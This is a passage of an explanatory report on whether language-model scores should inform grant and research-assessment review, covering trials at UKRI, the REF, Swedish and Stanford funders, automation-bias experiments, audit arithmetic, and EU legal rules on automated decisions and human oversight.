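The team presented its results to REF panel members in focus groups. Two participants favoured letting the model grade the articles for which its predictions were most certain, and one wanted no AI at all. The others preferred to keep people in charge of every grade and give them the predictions as extra information. Panels could use a prediction to break a tie, to check finished grades for anomalies or to replace a third reviewer.

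Thelwall and colleagues add that assessors might spend less time on articles for which the model's confidence was high. That would save time but risk automation bias, because assessors would be unlikely to catch the model's mistakes on those articles.

Participants also wanted rules on when assessors could see the predictions, to avoid influencing them too much. The researchers proposed hiding the predictions until a panel had graded at least half of its articles, had agreed on how to apply the scale and was dealing with the difficult cases that remained. One panel chair objected that postponing borderline decisions until then would create a lot of extra work.

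The delay would keep the predictions from influencing the grades that panels gave early on. But assessors would then see predictions for the articles they were least sure about, where the predictions would probably influence them most. The model's predictions for those articles may well be uncertain too. The researchers also wanted panels to see the estimated probability that each prediction was right, which would help only if assessors paid attention to it.

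The predictions would also have brought journal prestige back into the assessment. The REF forbids assessors to judge an article by its journal's impact factor, but the models used the journal's name and citation rate. Even the words from titles and abstracts seem to have improved the predictions mainly by revealing what kind of journal an article came from. An assessor who followed a prediction would therefore have relied on journal prestige without seeing the indicators behind it, whereas reviewers using Italy's citation grid could at least see them.

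According to one comment from the focus groups, when a university submitted several borderline articles, some panel members might have rounded them up or down at random so that the university's overall result came out right. No model could predict such grades, and a model's score that differed from one of them would not necessarily be wrong about the article.

The researchers recommended against using the predictions for real grades in the next REF and suggested only a pilot. They worried that academics would seek citations, prestigious journals and famous co-authors to raise their predicted grades. Leaving every grade to people would have reduced the risk of bad grades but saved almost no time, and saving time was the main reason for considering a model.

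### The 2029 exercise

The models of 2022 could not assess an article's content, but language models can at least process its text. Research England commissioned a report on their possible role, *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (2025). In its survey, three-quarters of respondents strongly disagreed with REF panels using AI to assess outputs, according to Times Higher Education. Two-thirds strongly disagreed with universities using it to help choose what to submit.

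People use these tools despite opposition. Richard Watermeyer, the report's lead author, said in the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* that they were "widely – if currently, quietly – used" and that people expected panel members to use them. He thought they could make the assessment cheaper and fairer. But if panel members use them quietly, the REF will have no record of which grades a machine influenced. An official system that showed everyone the same prediction at a known time would at least make its effect measurable.

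REF 2029 (2026), the team that runs the next exercise, published its final rules on 11 November 2026. The rules set out the criteria that expert panels will use, and all four main panels have agreed on shared criteria for the first time. A model that works in physics but not in history would fit badly with shared criteria. Universities have until November 2028 to submit their work, and the results will help allocate about £2 billion a year.

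Three weeks after the rules came out, a Research England official called the social acceptability of AI tools in the REF "a large challenge", according to Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026). A trial on past grant applications carries much less risk than an experiment in the REF, whose results affect universities' funding for years.

### Six language models and 2,267 grant applications

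*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,267 applications to two of UKRI's councils, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The applications came from four 2023 calls open to any topic. UKRI kept them in a secure system without internet access, so the researchers could use only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They chose four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and one version each of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.

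The researchers chose small and medium-sized models that a funder could run without expensive equipment, rather than frontier models. Stronger models might do better, but the results don't show a simple relation between sophistication and accuracy. The smallest Gemma did worst, but the largest Gemma did better than DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, which are slightly larger and work through a problem before answering.

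The models received UKRI's published criteria and scored each application on the reviewers' scale of 1 to 6. Because a model's answer varies between attempts, the researchers requested each score up to ten times in slightly different words and averaged the results. The models received only the application's sections on the project's vision and approach, whereas reviewers could also read about the team, the budget and the ethics.

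The models' raw scores were a poor match for the reviewers' scores. In the larger ESRC call, reviewers gave an average of 4.09 with a standard deviation of 0.83. The largest Gemma, the best model overall, averaged 4.86 with a standard deviation of only 0.25. If a funder showed reviewers these raw scores, it would mostly push them towards higher ratings. The researchers therefore compared only how the models and people ranked the applications.

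The table shows the average rank correlations for the best model. Panel members rated only applications that had done well enough with the reviewers.

| Call | Applications | Between two reviewers | Model and one reviewer | Between two panel members | Model and one panel member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC, first | 524 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| EPSRC, second | 709 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
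| ESRC, first | 282 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| ESRC, second | 752 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Average of the calls | | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The model agreed with a reviewer almost as well as another reviewer did, but this is partly because reviewers agreed little with each other, with a correlation of only 0.24. The model had a higher correlation, 0.26, with the average score of an application's reviewers. This does not mean that the model outperformed a reviewer, because an average is easier to agree with than a single opinion.

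The model looks much worse when compared with panel members, but the comparison is unfair. Panel members read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own ratings, which probably explains some of their agreement with each other. The model was not given this information. The panel also rated a narrower range of applications, which makes any ranking harder to match.

Given two applications from the same call, the model would have picked the one with the higher average reviewer score 57% to 61% of the time. Thelwall and colleagues consider this accuracy too low for final decisions but suggest a model could replace one reviewer or help identify the weakest applications for quick rejection.

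By a rough calculation, a funder that rejected the fifth of applications the model ranked lowest would lose about 11% of those that reviewers would have placed in their top fifth. Rejecting a fifth at random would lose 20%. The calculation assumes that model and reviewer scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.26 between them. Staff checking the model's rejections would therefore still have many good applications to find.

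### Swedish fellowships and Harvard reviews

An earlier test of similar models gave similar results. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) used 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. The largest Gemma again had the highest correlation, 0.33, so its lead in the British test was probably not just luck.

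Gemma achieved that result from titles and summaries alone, and its correlation fell to 0.24 when it received the full text. With so few applications, the drop could be due to chance, but the extra text did not help much. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses" rather than evaluations. A reviewer who has missed a flaw in the methods section can't count on such a score to reveal it.

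The models' scores also correlated more strongly with one another (0.34 on average) than with the experts' scores. As with the "la Caixa" Foundation's three models, a funder using several of them would probably not get independent assessments.

The human benchmark in this test, 0.62, is much higher than the British one, but it compares whole panels rather than single reviewers and rests on only 26 applications. The experts' scores are also a doubtful target for a model. Wennerås and Wold used the same applications in 1997 to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same score. Sandström and Thelwall removed personal information before giving the models the text. If bias affected the experts' scores, the models may have disagreed with them partly because the models' scores were fairer.

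Newer models have done far better at a different task, writing reviews of papers. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University took 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers and had Claude Opus, a commercial model, review the same papers. Three former journal editors compared ten pairs of reviews and preferred Claude's in 87% of cases, Times Higher Education reported. A second AI model chose Claude's review every time.

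The editors judged how good the reviews were, not whether the reviewer could tell a strong paper from a weak one. A review can be thorough and useful to an author without helping a funder choose between two applications. The sample of ten pairs was also very small, and the paper had not been peer reviewed. If the result holds, it gives funders reason for caution as well as hope, because in the MIT Solve trial the AI's written reasons made people follow its rejections more often. King and Worthington also warn that AI reviews could push science towards conventional ideas.

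### What a machine adds to a reviewer

A machine that is worse than a reviewer can still improve the reviewer's judgement if it makes different mistakes. Thelwall and colleagues do not calculate by how much, but their correlations allow an estimate. Suppose that every rating reflects an application's underlying quality plus an error, and that all the errors are independent. Two raters then agree only because both partly detect quality:

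correlation between two raters = first rater's correlation with quality × second rater's correlation with quality

Two reviewers have a correlation of 0.24, so each has a correlation with quality of √0.24, or 0.49. The machine and a reviewer have a correlation of 0.19, so the machine's correlation with quality is 0.19 / 0.49, or 0.39. If a funder puts two ratings on the same scale and averages them, the result has a correlation with quality of

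(a + b) / √(2 + 2c)

where a and b are the two raters' correlations with quality and c is the correlation between the raters. For one reviewer and the machine, this is (0.49 + 0.39) / √2.38, or 0.57. The table extends the same calculation to more reviewers.

| Ratings averaged | Estimated correlation with quality |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.39 |
| One reviewer | 0.49 |
| One reviewer and the machine | 0.57 |
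| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Three reviewers | 0.70 |
| Three reviewers and the machine | 0.72 |
| Four reviewers | 0.75 |

On these assumptions, adding a machine score to a single reviewer's score gives about three-fifths of the benefit of adding a second reviewer, at very little cost. The benefit is much smaller when a funder already has three reviewers.

The calculation holds only if the reviewer rates the application before seeing the machine's score. If she sees the score first and moves a third of the way towards it, her rating has a correlation with quality of 0.57, because it already combines her judgement with the machine's score. If the funder doesn't realise this and averages her rating with the machine's score, it counts that score twice. The machine's score then has two-thirds of the weight, and the correlation falls to 0.53, which wipes out more than half of the gain.

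The funder could avoid this by using her rating alone, but only if it knew that she had moved her rating by about the right amount. Reviewers differ in how far they move their ratings, and the medical-school experiments with invented scores suggest that some would also look for faults to justify a low score. The funder could also no longer use her rating to check the machine because, as in the Italian tests, some of the agreement between her rating and the machine's score would come from showing her the score.

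The errors may not be independent even if reviewers never see the score. Reviewers and language models may both give higher scores to confident prose or a fashionable topic. Some of their agreement would then come from this shared bias, and the machine score would add less than the table suggests. The same problem affects two reviewers with similar training, so the figure of 0.49 may partly measure what reviewers have in common rather than the quality of the research.

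### Trials on past applications

Applications to UKRI have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants it funds has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. An applicant's chance of success has therefore fallen by more than 70%. UKRI is opening the data behind up to 2,000 proposals to researchers who want to test whether AI could ease the work of reviewing.

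In September 2026, UKRI announced eight changes to how it assesses applications, starting in October. One is a trial of AI on past applications, which it will run with the UK Metascience Unit, a body that experiments with how funding works. UKRI promises to keep human judgement central to funding decisions.

The trial could go further than the test by Thelwall and colleagues, who did not have the panels' final scores. UKRI could count how many funded applications a model would have rejected, which matters more than a correlation when the model is used to screen applications. But funded researchers acknowledge their grants in papers and on their websites, and some models may have been trained on those pages. Such a model could favour an application because its training data included the finished project. Sandström and Thelwall thought this unlikely for the Swedish fellowships, since models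 seem to hold little information about individual academic documents. UKRI could check by testing the models on recent applications whose results were not yet public when the models' training ended.

UKRI is working with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland on a separate test of early rejection by its own staff. If it gave staff and a model the same past applications, it could see which would reject fewer fundable projects. As UKRI describes them, neither trial would show what staff do when they see a model's score. A model that performed well in the retrospective trial could still make staff worse at spotting its mistakes.

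The Estonian Research Council has begun a similar comparison, according to ERR News' *Prorector*. It is using projects that experts have already evaluated, and only those whose lead researcher has checked that nobody on the team objects. The council found that systems developed specifically for Estonia performed considerably worse than large language models, so it is using large language models, which it runs in closed environments. It hoped to draw its first conclusions before Christmas.

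The University of Tartu objected that the council had not explained what the AI would do, how it would relate to expert review or how the council would judge the results. Mari Moora, the university's vice-rector for research, also asked where the data would go and whether unconventional ideas would be assessed fairly. She pointed out that human experts have to declare conflicts of interest and that their reputations are at stake, while an AI's assessment is hard to challenge because it is hard to know what it is based on.

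Kristiina Tõnnisson, the council's director, replied that the experiment was meant to answer such questions, including whether AI favours familiar ideas. A comparison with past evaluations can only partly answer them. If the experts also undervalued unusual projects, a model that copied them would look accurate. The council would need to identify unconventional projects in some other way and check whether the model ranked them even lower than the experts had.

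Moora also worried that researchers might start writing for the algorithm instead of presenting their ideas in the way that best helps experts judge them. Past applications can't show whether this would happen, because their authors expected people to read them.

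## Ways to organise review so that human judgement counts

In estimates from the British data, a machine score helped most when the reviewer rated the application first and the funder then combined the two scores. Other designs guard against other failures, but most take some of the time an algorithm saves.

| Design | Failure it should prevent | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a rating before seeing the score | Anchoring on the score | Reviewers may ignore good advice | Experiments on meals, X-rays and invented crimes |
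| Hide which proposals the machine flagged | Agreeing because of the flag | Reviewers get no guidance | One distant medical parallel |
| Mix in unflagged proposals | Guessing that the whole pile is flagged | Extra checks | 13 controls in the Spanish trial |
| Require two votes to reject, one doubt to rescue | One reviewer's false rejection | More wasted reviews | Too few Spanish winners to judge |
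| Show uncertainty | Too much trust in a shaky score | Reviewers may misread it | Mostly discouraging |
| Withhold rationales | Persuasion by a wrong argument | Useful facts go unseen | The MIT Solve trial; other results conflict |
| Send a random sample of rejections to full review | False rejections that nobody notices | Full reviews of mostly weak proposals | Small samples reveal little |
| Give reviewers time and authority | Rubber-stamping | Part of the saving | Experiments on time, cases on authority |

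### When people with AI beat both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

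When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). One research team used the same interface for two tasks on which the AI was right 73% of the time. People identified birds correctly in 81% of cases alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews in 55% of cases alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

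Grant review may be one of the favourable cases, since a single reviewer seemed to track quality somewhat better than the best model in the British test. But that estimate rested on strong assumptions, and a better model could outperform the reviewer. The combination of human and algorithm also did worse in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a panel does, than in tasks where they created something.

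Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The figures are provisional because AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

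The update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to show whether this helped. The new finding is an association, but it favours having software check for duplicate proposals and missing budget lines while experts judge the ideas, rather than having both score the whole proposal.

### Judging before looking

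Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them answer first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to request it.

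When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its advice followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those in the forcing designs. Participants without AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). A rough calculation suggests that participants under the forcing designs did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right. They had become more sceptical of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

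Forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort, at least on the harder measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on a scale of "need for cognition". Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient. Grant reviewers are probably closer to the first group, though a personality score is weak evidence of how they will read their twentieth application.

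Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences were not statistically significant. Across the designs, people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when its advice was wrong. A funder that picks the design its reviewers like best may therefore pick the one that does least to stop them from following wrong advice.

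Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so their experiment does not show that answering first is better than a delay. Two later experiments tested the order directly.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's assessment along with each image, and eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second 65%. Recording a diagnosis first took no extra time. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its assessment at once improved their overall accuracy only slightly, because they followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

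The radiologists who answered first then changed only 5% of the diagnoses the AI disagreed with. If a funder's reviewers respond the same way, the funder will have protected their judgement but gained little from the score. The order hardly mattered for findings that needed urgent treatment, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over these anyway.

AI advice influenced laypeople much more. In the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 participants in Spain judged from witness statements how likely a defendant was to be guilty. The supposed AI contradicted the statements in one of three cases. In that case, 66% of participants who judged before seeing its advice were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

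The first group then saw the wrong advice too, and its accuracy fell to 43%, not significantly better than the 34% in the group that had the advice from the start. Only 10 of the 74 people in the first group adopted the AI's verdict, while another 32 settled on a medium probability of guilt. Bad advice can therefore do harm by making people less sure of a correct judgement, even when they don't adopt the advice. In a competition where one proposal in 20 wins, a proposal may lose because a reviewer lowers its score from 8 to 6, without going as far as the machine's 4.

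These results suggest that a funder should both collect and use each reviewer's first rating. The funder could combine this rating with the machine score using a formula, and let reviewers revise their ratings only when they can name something they had missed, such as a page of the budget.

### Flags, controls and single doubts

A reviewer who checks machine-flagged proposals is in a harder position, because a proposal reaches her only if the machine has recommended rejecting it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a loosely comparable case, in which some participants saw an AI's advice on which treatment plans to avoid. When the AI wrongly warned against a good plan, the share who chose that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. But this kind of advice had little effect on participants' decisions overall.

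Hiding the flags does not help if reviewers can guess them, as they could in the "la Caixa" Foundation's 2022 trial. Mixing in unflagged proposals would make guessing harder, but an even mix in 2025 would have meant checking 122 unflagged proposals as well as the 122 flagged ones. If a check takes a quarter as long as a full review, the extra checks would have used up more than a third of the net saving.

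The funder also has to decide what happens when reviewers reject a control. The safest rule is to send every control to full review regardless, because the test could otherwise eliminate good proposals that the machine had passed. If some of the controls later win funding, the funder learns how often its reviewers would have rejected a winning proposal.

Varying what reviewers know is cheaper. With 120 flagged proposals, a funder could tell reviewers about the flag for a random 60 and ask only for a quick check of the other 60. Suppose reviewers reject 62% of the first group and 50% of the second. The flag seems to have had an effect, but the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The funder would need to pool about three such rounds to distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

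The Spanish "reasonable doubt" rule, under which a flagged proposal goes to full review if even one reviewer doubts the flag, works well if reviewers can recognise good proposals. Suppose two reviewers, working independently, each doubt the flag on 70% of good proposals and 20% of weak ones. If one doubt is enough, they rescue 91% of the good proposals and 36% of the weak ones. If both must doubt the flag, they rescue 49% and 4%. The one-doubt rule therefore rescues nearly twice as many good proposals but nine times as many weak ones. If instead each reviewer doubts 30% of the flags regardless of quality, the rule rescues 51% of both kinds, which is no better than choosing at random.

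### Uncertainty and reasons

Reviewers may not discount a score even when they can see that it is uncertain. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Alex Moehring of Purdue University described a study in which he and his colleagues gave an AI's probabilities to more than 225 radiologists. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but on average its help did not make them more accurate. It improved their accuracy when its predictions were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain.

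Moehring found two errors behind this. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its assessment as fresh evidence although it came from the X-ray they had just read. Grant reviewers and language models also read the same text. If a reviewer likes the writing in a proposal and then sees a high score that the writing helped to produce, she may count the writing twice. The radiology result suggests that a funder should withhold uncertain scores instead of labelling them as uncertain. In the 2024 meta-analysis, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

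The Swiss National Science Foundation uses the uncertainty around its expected ranks to choose which proposals enter a draw, so no reviewer has to interpret a probability. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes another method, conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system can accept it. If it has several, a person chooses among them, which makes decisions more accurate on some tasks.

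Grant review has no right answers for calibrating such a set, only the verdicts of past panels. The method would also stop a reviewer from choosing an answer outside the set, which she would need to do when the machine scores an unusual idea too low.

In the MIT Solve trial, the AI's rationales made screeners more likely to agree with its rejections, which supports withholding rationales. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to performance, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The newer result may still be compatible with the trial. If an AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people follow it more often will raise their average accuracy, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes. A funder could show reviewers which passages to check and withhold the argument for rejection until they have given a rating.

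### AI reports late in an ordinary cycle

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test at a grant-making programme at Stanford University. The programme receives over 70 letters of interest each year. Generalist reviewers, including academics, practitioners and staff, shortlist about 15, which subject experts then examine more closely.

The programme built a system of AI agents that analysed each letter and the related research. Another agent then compared the letters in pairs, decided which was stronger and explained why. After more than a thousand comparisons, the system used the results to rank the letters with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players.

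In the 2025–26 cycle, reviewers first assessed proposals as usual. Key decision makers saw the AI reports only after they had the human assessments, shortly before they settled the shortlist. Stanford Impact Labs reports that the AI reports matched many of these assessments, informed decisions on marginal proposals and included points reviewers had missed. Staff also used the reports to find suitable experts and prepare interview questions.

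The programme does not report how many shortlisting decisions changed, and it had no comparison group that decided without the reports. The test therefore shows that decision makers found the reports useful, but not that they chose better. A funder that copied the design could record its shortlist just before revealing the reports, then send the experts both the proposals that decision makers added afterwards and those they dropped.

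The programme also tested the system on more than 200 applications from four earlier years. It identified the funded ones about as well as the generalist reviewers had. The comparison favoured the reviewers because their rankings had helped decide which proposals could be funded. The AI may also have had an advantage, because a search for related research could turn up publications from the funded projects, though the post does not say whether the system could find these.

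The AI ranking took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. But the programme still has people review every proposal, so for now the $200 is an extra cost.

### Auditing the rejected proposals

A funder that rejects proposals early can estimate its false rejections by sending a random sample of them to full review. Suppose it has rejected 100 proposals, two of which full review would have funded, and it audits 20. The probability that the sample misses both is

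(80/100) × (79/99) = 0.64

If a funder audits a random sample of 20 from 100 rejected applications, two of which were wrongly rejected, it will find neither about two-thirds of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to review 78 of the 100. Finding no false rejections in a sample of 20 is also weak evidence that they are rare, because even if there were 12 among the 100, the audit would miss them all about 6% of the time.

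The audit is an even weaker test of whether the screen works at all. In a competition that funds 4% of proposals, about 4% of the proposals rejected by a random screen would otherwise have won funding. An audit of 20 such rejections would find no winners about 44% of the time, so the random screen would often appear to make no mistakes.

Pooling audits from several rounds makes false rejections easier to detect. If a funder rejects 100 proposals a year, 2% of them wrongly, and audits 20, it will find at least one false rejection in five years about nine times in ten. But it has to assume that the model, the reviewers and the applicants stay much the same. It can learn more from a single round by comparing reviewers' scores instead of counting false rejections. If the audited proposals score far below those that passed the screen, the screen is removing weaker work, even if the sample contains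 no false rejections.

Auditing rejected proposals adds a moderate amount of work. In 2025, the "la Caixa" Foundation's screen spared its experts 228 reviews, and an audit of 20 rejected proposals would have reduced that saving by 60. The experts should not know which proposals are audits, because they might read them less carefully. An audited proposal must also be able to win funding, or the applicant would gain nothing when a mistake is found.

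### Time and the power to disagree

None of these designs helps if the reviewer cannot act on her judgement. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if she has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when and how to intervene, control over her own actions (including the ability to stay attentive), and the intention to do the job properly. The review of the cancelled American humanities grants did not meet two of these conditions, because the agency's acting chair could not change the outcome and the officials who could did not intend to review the grants properly.

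Reviewers pay less attention when they are short of time. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts moved on average about halfway from their first assessment to the AI's suggestion, whether this made their answer better or worse. The AI's influence appeared to increase under time pressure.

Funders can give reviewers more time for each check and still save work overall. If the Spanish reviewers had spent half as long on each check as a full review takes, instead of a quarter, the net saving in 2025 would have fallen from about 8% to 5% of the experts' work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the trade-off between trusting a machine too much and redoing all of its work. A funder has to choose a point between the two when it sets reviewers' workloads, before review begins.

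People with formal authority to overrule a score do not always use it. Agudo and colleagues cite figures for RisCanvi, a tool that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers all ratings and the tool may be right about most low-risk prisoners. Still, officials would probably have questioned more of the high ratings if they had known how often those were wrong.

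### Whether funders should have to prove that oversight works

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and concluded that governments rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. He argues that most research shows people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but typically in ways that make decisions worse.

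Green draws a second objection from this. If people cannot correct a flawed tool, requiring them to oversee it makes it look safe enough to adopt. It also lets managers shift the blame, since they can praise the algorithm's precision when they introduce it and point to the human decision when something goes wrong. Green gives the example of Austria's employment service, which promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a second opinion. He thinks an agency that trusts an algorithm only if people override it often should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

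Green wants to keep people involved in decisions, but he also wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it. An agency would first show that the task suits an algorithm, which depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would then show by experiment, first with laypeople and later with its own staff, that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve. The public or an elected body would have to approve this justification, and the agency would keep monitoring overrides afterwards.

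Under this scheme, a funder could probably automate a check for missing documents, which needs little discretion. Judging scientific promise needs a great deal of discretion, so Green would leave it entirely to people. The models in the British test ranked applications only slightly better than chance.

Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic. They call the evidence mixed, point to cases where people did catch a machine's errors, and ask under what conditions oversight works. One such case, which Green acknowledges, is the Allegheny hotline in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. After staff began using the tool, a larger share of the cases they chose to investigate led to services for the family, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020). The summary concludes that staff and tool together did better than either would have alone. A before-and-after comparison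 can at most support the claim that staff did better with the tool than without it, because the tool never decided by itself.

Green also argues that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask those same people to check the algorithms. This is less true of grant review, where funders want algorithms mainly to save time and reviewers seem to be at least as good as the models tested so far. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone where people were better than the AI to begin with, so Green's pessimism about oversight may not apply to grant review. But in the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found a large gain over people alone only where the AI was stronger, which is one more reason to take Green's demand for proof seriously.

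Funders cannot fully meet that demand, because nobody can say for certain which proposals deserved to win. But they can test whether rejection flags lead reviewers to discard past winners. A funder could take winning and losing applications from an earlier round and attach rejection flags at random, so that some reviewers see a given application with a flag and others see it without one. If reviewers discard 10% of the past winners without a flag and 30% with one, the flag causes them to discard an additional one in five. The reviewers would know that no money was at stake, and some might recognise a funded project. But the funder would have an estimate of the harm before using the flags on new applications, and could publish it for applicants to challenge.

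## Legal tests and public records of human review

Green's proposal would make public bodies prove that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. European Union law is less strict. One law restricts decisions made by a machine alone, and another will require developers to build certain AI systems so that people can overrule them.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about credit scores, gives reason to doubt that a funder complies just by having a member of staff sign every rejection.

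A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

The Court set out three conditions for Article 22. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. SCHUFA's calculation was automatic, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". The score itself counted as an automated decision because it played a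 "determining role" in what the bank did. The Court reasoned that on a narrower reading nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could claim that it had only prepared the decision, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court did not specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score for its ruling to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court took its account of the banks' reliance from the German court. "Almost all" therefore describes the banks in that case and does not set a percentage for other organisations.

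Suppose a public funder in the EU receives 1,000 applications for 50 research fellowships. A model predicts each applicant's productivity from their CV. Before any expert reads the applications, staff check the 300 with the lowest predictions and reject 297 of them. One rejected applicant claims that the model made the decision.

She has a good case. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting someone's performance at work, and its introductory text cites automated recruitment as an example of a decision with significant effects. Awarding a fellowship that pays a salary is similar to recruitment. The staff also followed the low scores about as consistently as the banks had followed SCHUFA's.

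But a high rejection rate can be misleading in a competition, where most applicants may be rejected anyway. With 50 awards for 1,000 applicants, about 285 of every 300 would be rejected even if the score had no bearing on the outcome. If a panel had read every application, its rejection of 285 of the 300 low scorers would therefore be no evidence that it had relied on the score. The 297 rejections are stronger evidence because they came before expert review, when only low scorers could be rejected. The "la Caixa" Foundation could defend itself better against such a claim because its reviewers return many flagged proposals to the competition.

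The SCHUFA case also involved two organisations, one that calculated the score and one that used it. A funder that runs its own model does both, so an applicant can ask it to explain the score as well as the decision. A court would have to decide whether the funder's final decision was automated in practice. It would probably look at what the staff read and how often they departed from the score, but the SCHUFA ruling does not settle this.

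If Article 22 applies, the funder may not use the automated decision unless one of three exceptions covers it: the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it and protects her rights, or she has explicitly consented. A funder that managed without the model the year before would struggle to show that the decision is necessary. The opt-out that the "la Caixa" Foundation offers is unlikely to count as explicit consent, because an applicant who ignores it has not agreed to anything. For a public funder, the safest basis is probably a law that authorises the screening.

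When a decision counts as automated, applicants can generally demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 does not require any of this of a funder whose staff really do decide, so a brief human check may leave a rejected applicant with fewer rights than she would have had if the decision had been fully automated.

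These rules may change because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the proposed amendments as still under negotiation.

### The AI Act's high-risk list

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must supply such a system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system.

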